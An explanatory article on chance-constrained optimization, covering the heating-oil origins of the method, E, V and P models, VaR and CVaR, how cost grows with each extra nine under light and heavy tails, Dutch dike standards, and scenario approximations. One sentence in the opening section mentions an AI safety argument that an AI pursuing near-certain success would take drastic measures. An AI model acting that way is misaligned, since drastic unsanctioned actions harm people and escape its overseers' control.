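# Chance-Constrained Optimization and the Effects of Extreme Reliability Targets

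## What a chance constraint is and where it came from

Chance-constrained optimization is a way of planning when the outcome depends partly on chance. The planner looks for the cheapest (or most profitable) decision that meets some requirement with at least a stated probability, such as 99% or 99.99%. This probability condition is the chance constraint. The technique comes from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with planning and scheduling in organizations, and has since spread widely. *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) gives the examples of a power company that must meet peak load, a supplier that limits how often it runs out of stock, an investor who caps a portfolio's downside, and a network designer who limits lost packets.

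The required probability is a single number in the model, but raising it from 90% to 99.9999% can change how much the planner spends, which failures the plan tolerates, and whether any acceptable plan exists. The issue has also come up in AI safety, where some people argue that an AI aiming for near-certain success would take drastic measures to achieve it.

### The heating-oil problem

By the mid-1950s, oil companies were using linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear quantity such as profit within linear limits such as refinery capacity, to decide how to blend gasoline. *Chemical and Petroleum*, a history by the operations research society INFORMS, traces the collaboration of Abraham Charnes and William Cooper to a chance lunch and a blending problem at Gulf. Planning heating oil production was harder because demand depends on the weather. Charnes and Cooper worked on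 this problem for Standard Oil of New Jersey with Gifford Symonds of Esso Standard Oil. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) describes a scheduler who has to divide production between refineries, deal with by-products and limited storage, and keep minimum supplies on hand, all before knowing how cold the winter will be.

Their first model was a game against nature. The company picks a schedule, and an imaginary opponent who has seen it picks the worst weather the rules allow, so the company chooses the schedule whose worst result is least bad. The team limited what nature could do, which helped. But cold snaps do not depend on where stocks are low, and Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the "clairvoyant malevolence" the method ascribes to nature did not fit how weather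 behaves.

A schedule that was safe against every winter would have been expensive, and it was also impossible, because demand in some winters would exceed the company's resources. Company policy was to supply all demand, since heating oil was a product of national importance and the company was its major supplier. But the team found several past occasions when the company could not meet demand from its own resources, and it took extraordinary measures outside the company's control to relieve the crisis.

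Charnes, Cooper and Symonds instead described the weather by a probability distribution and rewrote the policy as a rule that holds almost all the time. The policy had always had exceptions, and the new rule specified how often they could occur.

### The general form and a worked example

In its general form the problem reads:

minimize cost(x) subject to P(requirement met under decision x) ≥ 1 − ε

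Here x is the decision, P is probability, and ε is the failure allowance, the largest probability of failure that the constraint permits. People who work with very reliable systems often count reliability in nines, so 99.9% is three nines, a failure allowance of one in a thousand. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe allowances of 0.05 or less as typical for cautious decision makers, and they motivate the approach by arguing that plans that must work in every possible outcome are too conservative.

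To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a town must build a tank to hold its heating oil for the winter. Winter demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and each unit of capacity costs 1. The town wants the cheapest tank that meets demand with probability 99%, so ε = 0.01.

With one requirement and one random quantity the solution is short. The tank is large enough exactly when its capacity is at least the (1 − ε) quantile of demand, meaning the level that demand stays below with probability 1 − ε. For a normal distribution that quantile is the mean plus z standard deviations, where z depends only on ε. At 99%, z is 2.326, so

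capacity = 100 + 2.326 × 20 = 146.5

The town pays 146.5, of which 100 covers an average winter and 46.5 is reserve. Setting ε = 0 gives no answer, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and so no finite tank covers every winter. This is partly an artefact of the normal distribution, since a real town cannot burn an infinite amount of oil, but the heating-oil team met the same difficulty in practice.

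The constraint also does not depend on the size of a shortage. A winter that is one unit short counts as one failure, the same as a winter that is fifty units short.

Now suppose there are two towns, each with its own tank and the same demand distribution. An individual chance constraint applies to each requirement separately, so each tank must suffice with probability 99%. Two tanks of 146.5 satisfy that, for a total cost of 293. A joint chance constraint applies to the requirements together, so with probability 99% neither town must run short. If the two demands are independent, tanks of 146.5 both suffice only 98% of the time, and each tank has to grow to about 151.5, for a total cost of 303. If shared weather makes the demands always rise and fall together, the original tanks already satisfy the joint constraint. A joint constraint therefore requires knowing how the risks are related,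 and it is usually much harder to compute with.

The town decides on the tank once, before the winter. Charnes and colleagues also considered plans in which a decision can be a rule that responds to what the planner has observed so far, such as "refine more in January if December was cold". For such plans, a chance constraint can be total or conditional. Suppose one December in 200 is so cold that the plan is bound to fail afterwards. A total chance constraint of 99% averages over all winters, so the plan can still satisfy it, because those Decembers use up only half of the failure allowance. A conditional chance constraint requires 99% reliability given the December that was observed, so the plan violates it. Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, point out that after some observations there may be no decision left that satisfies the conditional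 constraint.

### Three objectives: the E, V and P models

A chance constraint determines which plans are acceptable, but the planner still needs a way to choose among them. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), Charnes and Cooper set out three objectives. The E-model picks the plan with the best expected value. The V-model picks the plan with the least variance, or spread of outcomes around the average. The P-model picks the plan with the greatest probability of reaching a fixed target. They showed that, under certain conditions, a problem with any of these objectives can be turned into an ordinary optimization problem with no random elements.

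The three can disagree completely. Say a firm needs a return of 10 and has three acceptable projects:

- Project A returns 200 with probability 10%, and otherwise nothing.
- Project B returns 12 with probability 95%, and otherwise nothing.
- Project C returns 5 for certain.

The E-model selects A, whose average return is 20, compared with 11.4 for B. The V-model selects C, which has no variance, even though C never reaches the target. The P-model selects B. Charnes and Kirby defend the P-model by arguing that people and firms often prefer a good chance of a moderate gain to a small chance of a large one.

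Under the P-model, or probability maximization, a plan gets no credit for exceeding the target. If project B returned 12,000 instead of 12, its score would still be 95%. Charnes and Kirby observe that, as a result, many plans typically tie for best. The P-model can also lead a planner to gamble when the target is otherwise out of reach. In the tank example, the P-model reverses the problem, so the town fixes its budget and maximizes the probability of getting through the winter. A budget of 130 gives a probability of 93.3%, and a budget of 146.5 gives the same 99% as before.

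Charnes and Cooper connected the P-model to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, a word he formed from "satisfy" and "suffice". Simon, who studied how people and organizations make decisions, had proposed that they often look for a result that is good enough instead of the best one. The target in a P-model defines what counts as good enough. In *Satisficing Models Under Uncertainty*, Jaillet, Jena and colleagues (2022) credit Charnes and Cooper with first putting the idea into a mathematical model of success probability, and follow that usage in their own models.

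The word can mislead, though, because a satisficer in the ordinary sense accepts any option above a threshold and then stops looking. A P-model planner accepts a modest payoff but maximizes the probability of getting it, and so will choose a plan with a 99.9% chance over one with a 99% chance.

### Measures of loss, and the shape of the tail

The P-model fixes a level and optimizes the probability, but one can also fix the probability and optimize the level. *Stochastic Programming with Aspiration or Fractile Criteria* treats both approaches. In finance, a level of this kind is called value at risk (VaR), the loss that is exceeded only with a stated small probability. If a bank's one-day VaR at 1% is $10 million, for example, it loses more than $10 million on about one day in a hundred. Capping VaR is the same as imposing a chance constraint on the loss. In the town's case, 146.5 is the 1%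 VaR of winter demand.

VaR shares the blindness to size that the tank example showed, because it does not register how bad the bad days are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. If the bank loses $16 million on average over its worst 1% of days, its CVaR at 1% is $16 million. A standard formula gets CVaR from a small minimization over a trial level τ:

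CVaR = the minimum over τ of [τ + (1/ε) × E(the amount by which the loss exceeds τ)]

E stands for the expected value, and the excess counts as zero whenever the loss is below τ. For the tank, the best τ is the VaR, 146.5. The excess demand above that level averages 0.068 units over all winters. Dividing by 0.01 gives 6.8, and adding this to 146.5 gives a CVaR of 153.3. A town that wants its tank to cover the average demand of its worst 1% of winters therefore needs a tank of 153.3 units. A CVaR requirement is always at least as strict as the chance constraint with the same ε.

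How far apart the two are depends on the tail of the distribution, where the extreme values lie. In a light tail, the probability of extreme values falls exponentially or faster as they grow, while in a heavy tail it falls only as a power of their size. The normal distribution is light-tailed. The chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 44, and the chance of landing more than four above it is about 1 in 32,000. Under a power law with exponent 2, which is heavy-tailed, doubling the size of a loss only divides its probability by four, however large the loss already is. Blanchet, Jorritsma and Zwart (2024), in *Optimization Under Rare Events*, study chance constraints with very small allowances and find that much of their behavior depends on whether the tail is light or heavy.

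### Success targets, harm limits and the levels people ask for

A chance constraint can express either a success target or a harm limit. A success target is the minimum required probability that a task gets done. For example, fifth-generation mobile networks have a service class for ultra-reliable low-latency communication, which TU Berlin's *URLLC* defines by the requirement to deliver small packets within one millisecond with a reliability of at least 99.999%. A harm limit is the maximum allowed probability that the system's own actions cause a specified harm. Aviation has many such limits. The International Federation of Airworthiness cites European conditions for one category of vertical take-off aircraft that limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion and minor failures to one in a thousand flight hours.

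An aircraft can meet a limit on failures in flight by staying in its hangar, but a transmitter can't meet a requirement to deliver packets by staying silent.

The table gives some levels from real fields.

| Field | Failure to avoid | Failure allowance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bond portfolios | Default | About 1 in 10,000 | Blanchet and colleagues |
| Ultra-reliable 5G links | Packet lost or late | 1 in 100,000 | TU Berlin |
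| European grid reserves | Reserves too small for a disturbance | Below 1 in 100,000 | Blanchet and colleagues |
| Some bridge design and aircraft control | Rare structural or control event | 1 in a billion | Blanchet and colleagues |

The bond figure of 1 in 10,000 is a default rate, and it doesn't match the record very well except for the top grades or in good years. S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) gives the long-run share of companies defaulting within a year as 0.02% for those rated AA, 0.05% for A and 0.14% (about 1 in 700) for BBB, the lowest investment grade. Only AAA companies, none of which defaulted within a year of holding that rating, did better than 1 in 10,000. The rate also varies widely from year to year. No investment-grade company defaulted in 19 of the 44 years from 1981 to 2024, but 0.42% did in 2008.

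Reliability in mobile networks may be higher than the table suggests. *A Comprehensive Survey of 5G URLLC and Challenges in the 6G Era* (2025) gives packet success probabilities ranging from five nines (99.999%) to nine nines (99.9999999%).

A number of nines means little without knowing whether it applies per packet, per hour or per year. In the grid example, the European goal is that reserves should prove too small no more than once in 20 years. Operators usually buy reserves by the hour, and 20 years contain about 175,000 hours, so the allowed probability of a shortfall is below 1 in 100,000 per hour. Counted by the year, the same goal allows a probability of about 1 in 20.

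In aviation the usual unit is the flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, includes a method for calculating an average probability per flight hour, though manufacturers may show compliance in other ways. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, so engineers have to establish a figure like one in a billion by calculation.

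## What each additional nine costs

A heating-oil tank large enough for 99% of winters costs the town 146.5. Raising the target to 99.9999% adds a third to the cost if demand follows a normal distribution, but multiplies it by a hundred under some other distributions.

### From a probability to a formula

The formula for the tank's size, mean plus z standard deviations, comes from rewriting the chance constraint as an ordinary inequality. With D for the winter's demand, μ and σ for its mean and standard deviation, and x for the capacity, the constraint is

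P(D ≤ x) ≥ 1 − ε

Subtracting μ from the demand and dividing by σ gives a standard normal variable, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If Φ(t) is the probability that such a variable is at most t, the constraint becomes

Φ((x − μ)/σ) ≥ 1 − ε

Since Φ always increases, this holds exactly when

x ≥ μ + zσ, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

The last line contains no random variables, and operations researchers call it the deterministic equivalent of the chance constraint. Structural engineers measure reliability by z, which they call the "reliability index". According to ENW, the Dutch expert network on flood protection, new buildings whose collapse would have the most serious consequences must have an index of 4.3, which allows a failure probability of 1 in 120,000 over the building's working life.

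For the tank, z rises from 2.326 at 99% to 3.719 at 99.99% and 4.753 at 99.9999%, and the capacity rises from 146.5 to 174.4 and 195.1. Going from 99% to 99.9999% cuts the town's shortages by a factor of 10,000 and requires 33% more capacity. Each nine adds less capacity than the one before, from 15.3 for the step from 99% to 99.9% down to 9.8 for the step from 99.999% to 99.9999%.

Now suppose that demand follows a power law with index 2 and scale 1, so that P(D > x) = 1/x² for every x above 1. The deterministic equivalent is even simpler:

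x = 1/√ε

The required capacities are 10, 100 and 1,000. They start lower than in the normal case because typical demand is much smaller (the average is 2), but each additional nine multiplies the required capacity by about 3.2, and the four extra nines multiply it by 100. Heating demand doesn't follow this pattern, though some financial losses come closer to it.

An exponential tail lies between the two cases. If P(D > x) = exp(−x/s), the required capacity is s × ln(1/ε), and each additional nine adds about 2.3s of capacity. So one can't estimate the capacity needed for a 99.9999% target well without knowing the tail.

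### Scaling laws

One tank is a very simple problem, and deterministic equivalents are hard to find for more complicated ones. But the cost follows a similar pattern in much larger problems as the failure allowance shrinks, as Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, proved. For systems that become more reliable by adding capacity, their result reads

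minimum cost ≈ C × s(ε)^r

Here s(ε) is the level that the heaviest-tailed uncertain quantity exceeds with probability ε, and C is a constant. The exponent r describes how decisions have to grow with the shocks, and it equals 1 when shocks twice as large require twice the capacity. The ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as ε goes to zero.

The growth of s(ε) depends on the tail:

- Light tail, where P(shock > t) falls roughly like exp(−t^γ): s(ε) grows roughly like (log 1/ε)^(1/γ).
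- Heavy tail, where P(shock > t) falls roughly like t^(−γ): s(ε) grows roughly like (1/ε)^(1/γ).

When r = 1, doubling the budget divides the failure probability by four if the shocks follow a power law of index 2. If the shocks are normal (γ = 2), doubling the budget raises the failure probability to the fourth power in the limit, which would turn one in a million into one in 10^24.

These laws hold only in the limit. For a normal distribution, the light-tail law replaces z with √(2 ln(1/ε)), which gives 3.03 at 99%, where the true value is 2.33. At 99.9999% it gives 5.26 against a true 4.75, which is still 11% too high. The laws are therefore more useful for comparing tails than for sizing a tank.

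Deo and Murthy also computed costs for a network of 5 factories that supplies 50 distribution centres. When they drew demands from a gamma distribution, whose tail is close to exponential, each additional nine added roughly the same amount to the cost. When they used a power law with index 3, costs grew at about the predicted rate, which in the limit slightly more than doubles the cost with each nine. They also proved that misjudging how the demands move together raises the cost by at most a constant factor as ε shrinks, whereas misjudging how fast the individual tails fall changes the rate at which the cost grows.

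Some systems become more reliable by doing less. Blanchet and colleagues study a firm that maximizes profit while keeping an adverse event rare. In the simplest case the firm chooses its exposure x to a risk with random loss L per unit, and xL may exceed 1 only with probability ε. The firm has to shrink its exposure as ε falls, and its profit shrinks too:

- Light tail: profit ≈ C / q⁻¹(log 1/ε), where q(t) grows like −log P(loss > t).
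- Heavy tail: profit ≈ C / F̄⁻¹(ε), where F̄⁻¹(ε) is the total loss that the firm's risk factors exceed with probability ε.

If L is a standard normal variable, the largest permitted exposure is 1/z. This falls from 0.43 at 99% reliability to 0.21 at 99.9999%, so the firm keeps about half its business. If L follows the power law with index 2, the exposure falls from 0.1 to 0.001 over the same range, and the firm keeps 1% of its business.

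Blanchet and colleagues' laws require linear profits, a fixed number of risks, no negative losses, tails that fall in a regular way and, in the heavy-tailed case, an index above 1. Deo and Murthy's laws allow more general constraints, but they require that the planner can always scale a decision up (or down, where less exposure is safer) and that doing so protects against proportionally larger shocks. A town with room for a tank of at most 180 violates the first assumption, and its reliability cannot exceed about 99.997%.

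### The implied price of failure

None of this tells the town whether it should buy the nines. For that it needs to know what a shortage costs. Suppose a shortage costs L, whatever its size, and the town minimizes the price of the tank plus the expected cost of shortages:

x + L × P(D > x)

One more unit of capacity costs 1 and lowers the probability of a shortage by f(x), the density of demand at x. At the minimum the two effects balance, so 1 = L × f(x), and therefore

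L = 1 / f(x)

If capacity costs c per unit instead of 1, then L = c / f(x). The balance point is a minimum only where the density is falling, as it is in the upper tail. For a chosen reliability, the formula also gives the implied price of failure, which is the cost of failure at which a cost-minimizer would have chosen that reliability anyway.

| Required reliability | Capacity, normal demand | Implied price of one failure | Capacity, power-law demand | Implied price of one failure |
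|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 146.5 | 750 | 10 | 500 |
| 99.99% | 174.4 | 50,000 | 100 | 500,000 |
| 99.9999% | 195.1 | 4 million | 1,000 | 500 million |

With normal demand, the total cost rises by a third from the top row to the bottom one, while the implied price rises more than 5,000-fold. The implied price is about the cost of the next nine divided by 2.3ε, which explains most of its rise. If each nine costs roughly the same, the implied price grows tenfold with every nine.

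In *Optimization under rare chance constraints*, Tong, Subramanyam and Rao (2020) argue that chance constraints are attractive for rare disasters because the cost of a disaster is often difficult or impossible to estimate. That is a fair reason for using them, but choosing a reliability target still implies a cost. A town that insists on 99.9999% acts as if one winter with a shortage were as bad as losing 4 million, about 20,000 times what the tank costs. That may well be right if people would freeze to death in a shortage, but if they would put on coats and buy oil from the next town, the money spent on extra reliability would do more good elsewhere.

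The implied price depends on how many winters the tank's cost is spread over. The table assigns all of it to a single winter. If the tank lasts 50 winters and the town ignores interest, the implied price at 99.9999% falls to about 80,000 per shortage. The calculation also treats all shortages as equally bad and assumes the town cares only about average costs.

### Redundancy, shared causes and targets out of reach

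Nines can be cheap even without a light tail if the planner can buy independent backups. Suppose each pump fails to start 1% of the time, failures are independent, and one working pump is enough. Two pumps then fail together once in 10,000 attempts, and three fail together once in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Each extra pump adds two nines and costs the same as the one before.

The independence does all the work here. Suppose that a power cut with probability 1 in 10,000 disables every pump at once. With n pumps the failure probability is now

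1/10,000 + (9,999/10,000) × 0.01ⁿ

The system's chance of failure is then about 1 in 5,000 with two pumps, 1 in 9,901 with three and 1 in 9,999 with four. Three pumps achieved six nines, or a failure chance of one in a million, when failures were independent, but the chance is now about a hundred times higher. To justify a fourth pump, the owner would have to value avoiding a failure at about a million times the price of a pump. Halving the chance of a power cut would reduce the risk more than adding any number of further pumps.

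The power cut sets a floor on the probability of failure. If ε is 1 in 100,000, no number of pumps satisfies the constraint, so the optimization problem has no solution. The same is true at exactly 1 in 10,000, because the second term never reaches zero. Tong and colleagues describe an extreme case of infeasibility, in which every decision fails in every scenario. But a target is already out of reach if every available decision fails in the same group of scenarios and that group has a total probability above ε. The planner can then relax the target or look for options missing from the model, such as a generator.

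A floor can also hide inside an ordinary formula. Suppose the town needs 100 units of oil and its supplier delivers a random fraction of whatever the town orders. The fraction follows a normal distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.3. An order of x delivers 0.9x on average with a standard deviation of 0.3x, so the deterministic equivalent is

0.9x − z × 0.3x ≥ 100

The town has to order 194 units for 90% reliability, 495 for 99% and about 2,700 for 99.8%. No order is large enough for 99.9%, because z exceeds 3 and the left side of the constraint is negative for every x. In this model, the supplier has a 0.13% chance of delivering nothing (strictly, zero or less, since the normal distribution is only a rough fit), and a larger order doesn't reduce that chance. If the town splits the order equally between two independent suppliers, the chance of receiving nothing drops to about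 1 in 90,000, and a total order of 409 units is enough for 99.9% reliability.

Unlike a set of backups, a dike system fails if any one section is breached, so its sections face a joint chance constraint, like the two towns' tanks. If ten sections fail independently, each needs one more nine than the system does. But ENW points out that high water drives many of the ways a dike can fail, so some failures coincide. This shared cause helps, because each section then needs less reliability to meet the same system target.

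### What nines have cost on the Dutch coast

In February 1953 a storm flood killed more than 1,800 people in the south-west of the Netherlands. The government appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Committee, and asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes ought to be. Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. The mathematician van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, worked instead from a discovery by the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder. On logarithmic paper, the yearly frequencies of high tides at Hook of Holland lay close to a straight line, with no sign of an upper limit. The fitted line was

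h = 2.03 − 0.75 log₁₀ p

where h is the sea level in metres and p is the probability that the sea exceeds it in a given year. This is an exponential tail, so every nine takes the same 0.75 metres of dike. The cost of heightening was also nearly linear over the range that mattered. At the lowest estimate that van Dantzig considered reasonable, 42 million guilders a metre, a nine cost about 32 million guilders. His highest estimate for the value of the property behind the dikes was 10 billion.

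He then did the implied-price calculation in the forward direction, starting from the loss and looking for the height. In its simplest form, his condition for the best height is

k = a × p × V / r

where k is the cost per metre, V the loss in a flood, r the yearly interest rate and a the rate at which the logarithm of p falls with each metre. The left side is the cost of the last metre, and the right side is the value today of all the future losses that it prevents, per metre. After allowing for sinking land, a rising sea and growing wealth, he arrived at roughly 6 metres. On his fitted line that corresponds to about 1 in 200,000 a year. The standard that the country adopted for Central Holland, 1 in 10,000, corresponds to about 5 metres.

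Because of the exponential tail, the best dike height hardly depends on the size of the loss, V. With the lowest decay rate a that van Dantzig used, doubling V adds only 27 centimetres. When he tried to include the value of human lives, any sum per life that seemed acceptable as a general norm barely raised the dike, and he thought it senseless to add an extra centimetre for that reason. He concluded that the authorities would have to choose a multiplier for V themselves, to cover both the deaths and the wider shock of a flood.

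His solution kept the flood probability the same after each round of construction. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) showed that this is a mistake in a growing economy. Under some conditions, the best policy keeps the expected yearly loss within a constant range, so a dike needs more nines of reliability as the property behind it becomes more valuable.

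Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, repeated the exercise for nearly the whole country. The cost of a tenfold cut in flood probability ranged from €4 million for one small area to €850 million for the Betuwe, a large area between branches of the Rhine. He found that one could predict the best standard quite well from two numbers:

best return period in years ≈ 38 × (flood damage / cost of one nine)

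A return period of 4,000 years means a flood probability of 1 in 4,000 a year. Van Dantzig's simple condition gives the same formula with 2.3/r in place of 38. At the 5.5% discount rate Kind used, 2.3/r is 42, which is surprisingly close to 38 given that Van Dantzig's condition omits economic growth and sea-level rise.

The rule can also be solved for the flood damage that would justify an existing standard. That damage equals the return period times the cost of one nine, divided by 38. The table applies this formula to four areas under the legal standards of the time.

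| Area | Cost of one nine | Projected damage, 2050 | Legal standard (per year) | Damage that would justify it | Kind's best standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Holland coast | €313 million | €68 billion | 1/10,000 | €82 billion | 1/9,300 |
| Betuwe | €850 million | €71 billion | 1/1,250 | €28 billion | 1/2,700 |
| Western Zeeuws-Vlaanderen | €280 million | €1.9 billion | 1/4,000 | €29 billion | 1/200 |
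| Gelderse Vallei, Rhine side | €14 million | €58 billion | 1/1,250 | €0.5 billion | 1/159,600 |

The standard for the South Holland coast, which grew out of van Dantzig's calculation, makes good economic sense. The one for western Zeeuws-Vlaanderen made economic sense only if a flood there would do 15 times the damage that Kind projected. In the Gelderse Vallei, the law set the standard at 1 in 1,250, although the next nine would have cost very little. These differences are largely due to how the standards were chosen. The Delta Committee set the other coastal standards by comparing potential damage with that in Central Holland, without considering construction costs. A later committee chose the river standard and gave a lot of weight to the harm that dike works had done to the landscape.

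These estimates are rough. Kind's typical 80% interval for the best standard spans a factor of five, and his damage figures include about €7 million for each death. But the gaps in the last two rows are much larger than a factor of five. Kind also rejected the 2008 advice of a second Delta Committee to make standards at least ten times stricter everywhere. The costs of that extra nine in his appendix total about €12 billion, and in many coastal areas the benefits would not have covered them.

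The present rules, in force since 2017, combine cost-benefit analysis with a chance constraint. *Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland* (Slootjes and van der Most, 2016) explains that the designers calculated two flood probabilities for most stretches of dike and kept the stricter one. One came from a cost-benefit analysis like Kind's, and the other from the requirement that nobody behind the dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. For six stretches where a flood could kill especially many people, they tightened the result by one class. Most standards lie between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year, and Dutch Water Sector gives 1 in a million as the strictest. Slootjes and van der Most expected the new standards to cut the yearly economic risk by a factor of more than 25.

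The cost has been harder to predict than the formulas imply. In 2023 the responsible ministry estimated that strengthening the defences until 2050 would cost between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion, compared with the €12.6 billion budgeted, according to NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023). The ministry had found that about 2,000 kilometres needed work rather than 1,500, and it attributed the wide range to construction costs, inflation and scarce labour. The defences must meet the standards by 2050, and the government's Delta Programme reports that most of the main flood defences do not meet them yet.

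## How solutions are computed when failures must be very rare

Sizing one tank requires only a single quantile. Most real problems involve many decisions and many uncertain quantities, so the chance constraint rarely reduces to a formula and planners approximate it. The choice of approximation affects both the plan and the computing time. Most approximations produce plans that are safer than the target requires. At 99.99% or 99.999% reliability, this extra safety can add more to the plan's cost than the target itself does, even when the planner knows the true distribution or can draw unlimited samples from it.

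### Two sources of difficulty

Suppose two towns each need 100 units of oil in an ordinary winter. In 1% of winters a cold spell hits the first town, which then needs 200, and in another 1% it hits the second. The towns want a 99% chance that neither runs short. Tanks of 200 and 100 achieve this, and so do tanks of 100 and 200. But two tanks of 150, the average of these plans, fail in both kinds of cold winter, or 2% of the time. The set of acceptable plans is therefore not convex, because a mixture of two acceptable plans can be unacceptable. In a convex problem, an optimizer that keeps making small improvements ends up at the best plan. Without convexity it can get stuck at a worse one, and it may have to compare many choices of which failures to tolerate. Küçükyavuz and Jiang note that chance-constrained problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them in time that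 grows only polynomially with their size.

The second difficulty is computing the probability of failure, which is an integral over the tail of a high-dimensional distribution. *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) gives an example with a linear constraint and independent, uniformly distributed uncertain quantities. Its acceptable set is convex for any ε up to one half, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the probability to many digits in a reasonable time, and a small ε requires many digits. Simulation is also slow, because estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% takes a million samples, and the optimizer needs such an estimate for every plan it considers.

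Some problems do have convex feasible sets. The best-known result, by the Hungarian mathematician András Prékopa, concerns plans that must cover random requirements, as the tanks do. It applies if the density of the requirements is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is a concave function, as it is for normal, exponential and uniform distributions. Prékopa showed that the probability of success is then log-concave in the plan. If two plans each succeed with probability 99%, a mixture with weights λ and 1 − λ succeeds with probability at least

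0.99^λ × 0.99^(1−λ) = 0.99

so the mixture is acceptable as well. This removes the first difficulty but not the second. Nemirovski regards the normal distribution as essentially the only general case in which a linear chance constraint has neither.

### The scenario approach

The scenario approach avoids computing the probability:

1. Draw N independent samples, or scenarios, of the uncertain quantities.
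2. Replace the chance constraint with N ordinary constraints, which require the decision to work in every scenario.
3. Solve the resulting problem, which is convex if each of the ordinary constraints is convex in the decision.

Because the scenarios are random, the solution is too, and an unlucky draw can produce a decision whose failure probability exceeds ε. The planner therefore also chooses β, the acceptable probability of such a draw.

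For a single tank, the solution is the largest demand in the sample. It is too small only if all N demands fall below the 1 − ε quantile, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and β at one in a million, about 138,000 scenarios are enough. Problems with more decision variables need more scenarios, because the optimizer has more freedom to fit its decision to the particular sample. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi proved in 2006 that, for n decision variables, it is enough to take

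N = (2/ε) ln(1/β) + 2n + (2n/ε) ln(2/ε)

With ten decision variables and the same ε and β, this comes to about 2.3 million scenarios. Nearly 2 million of them come from the last term. A later bound, which Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026) quote in *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, has no such term:

N = (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + n)

It asks for about 476,000 scenarios in the same case.

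Both bounds hold for any distribution. Raising confidence so that a bad draw is a thousand times less likely adds only 138,000 scenarios, but each extra nine of reliability multiplies the number of scenarios by ten or slightly more, and every scenario adds at least one constraint. Nemirovski considers the approach prohibitively slow when the allowed failure probability is 1 in 100,000 or less, a level engineers often need.

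The approach is also more cautious than the chance constraint it replaces. It uses enough scenarios to guard against unlucky draws, so a typical draw gives more reliability than the planner asked for. The table shows the effect on a single tank, using the 2006 bound with β at one in a million. The scenario columns give the median tank size, so half of all draws would produce a larger tank.

| Required reliability | Normal demand: exact tank | Normal demand: scenario tank | Power-law demand: exact tank | Power-law demand: scenario tank |
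|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 146.5 | 171 | 10 | 74 |
| 99.99% | 174.4 | 194 | 100 | 827 |
| 99.9999% | 195.1 | 212 | 1,000 | 9,040 |

With power-law demand (index 2, as before), the scenario tank is 7.4 times too large at 99% and 9 times too large at 99.9999%. Similarly, Blanchet and colleagues proved that when a firm uses the 2006 count to limit its exposure to a heavy-tailed risk, the fraction of the attainable profit that it keeps tends to zero as ε shrinks. Their theorems imply that the loss of profit fades with light tails, because profit then depends on the logarithm of the number of scenarios, although they state that the same result holds in both cases. The normal columns agree with the theorems, as the excess falls from 17% to 8%. With the later bound, the tank for power-law demand stays about 6.5 times too large at every target.

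Heavy tails also make the computed tank size vary more from one draw of scenarios to the next. At 99.99% reliability, the middle 80% of draws give tank sizes between 188 and 201 when demand is normally distributed, but between about 450 and 2,100 when it follows a power law. Blanchet and colleagues show that this relative spread persists however many scenarios the planner uses.

### Allowing some samples to fail

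Sample average approximation is closer to the original constraint. The planner again draws N samples but accepts any decision that fails in at most a fraction ε of them. The optimizer must therefore choose which samples the decision may fail in. With 1,000 samples and an allowance of 5%, there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50. The planner adds a yes-or-no variable for each sample and passes the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a program for problems with such variables. Küçükyavuz and Jiang review ways to shorten the search. For example, a tank smaller than the 51st-largest sampled demand would fail in more than 50 samples, so the solver can rule it out.

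This method can produce solutions that fail more often than the target allows. If ε is below 1/N, no sample may fail, and the problem becomes a scenario problem with far too few scenarios. Deo and Murthy tested the method on a supply network with 30 distribution centres, using 1,000 samples and repeating the experiment 32 times. With light-tailed demand, solutions computed for a 99% reliability target achieved 95.3% on average. Those computed for a 99.999% target achieved 97%, so they failed about 3,000 times as often as the target allowed. In a heavy-tailed version with a separate constraint for each centre, reliability levelled off at about 99.6%.

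Deo and Murthy suggest solving the problem at a reliability that the data can support and then scaling up the decision. For the power-law tank, raising the reliability from 99% to 99.99% means multiplying the capacity by 10. The planner needs to estimate how fast the tail falls, but not the whole distribution.

### CVaR as a stand-in

A chance constraint is awkward partly because it counts failures with a function that jumps from 0 to 1 when the loss crosses zero. One can replace the jump with a convex function that never lies below it. For any positive t,

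P(loss > 0) ≤ E[max(1 + loss/t, 0)]

A convex function with an adjustable parameter t can give an upper bound on the probability of failure. If the bound is at most ε, so is the probability. Choosing t to make the bound as tight as possible gives the requirement that the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) be at most zero, which means that the worst fraction ε of cases must be acceptable on average. Nemirovski shows that no other convex function gives a less cautious constraint when used this way.

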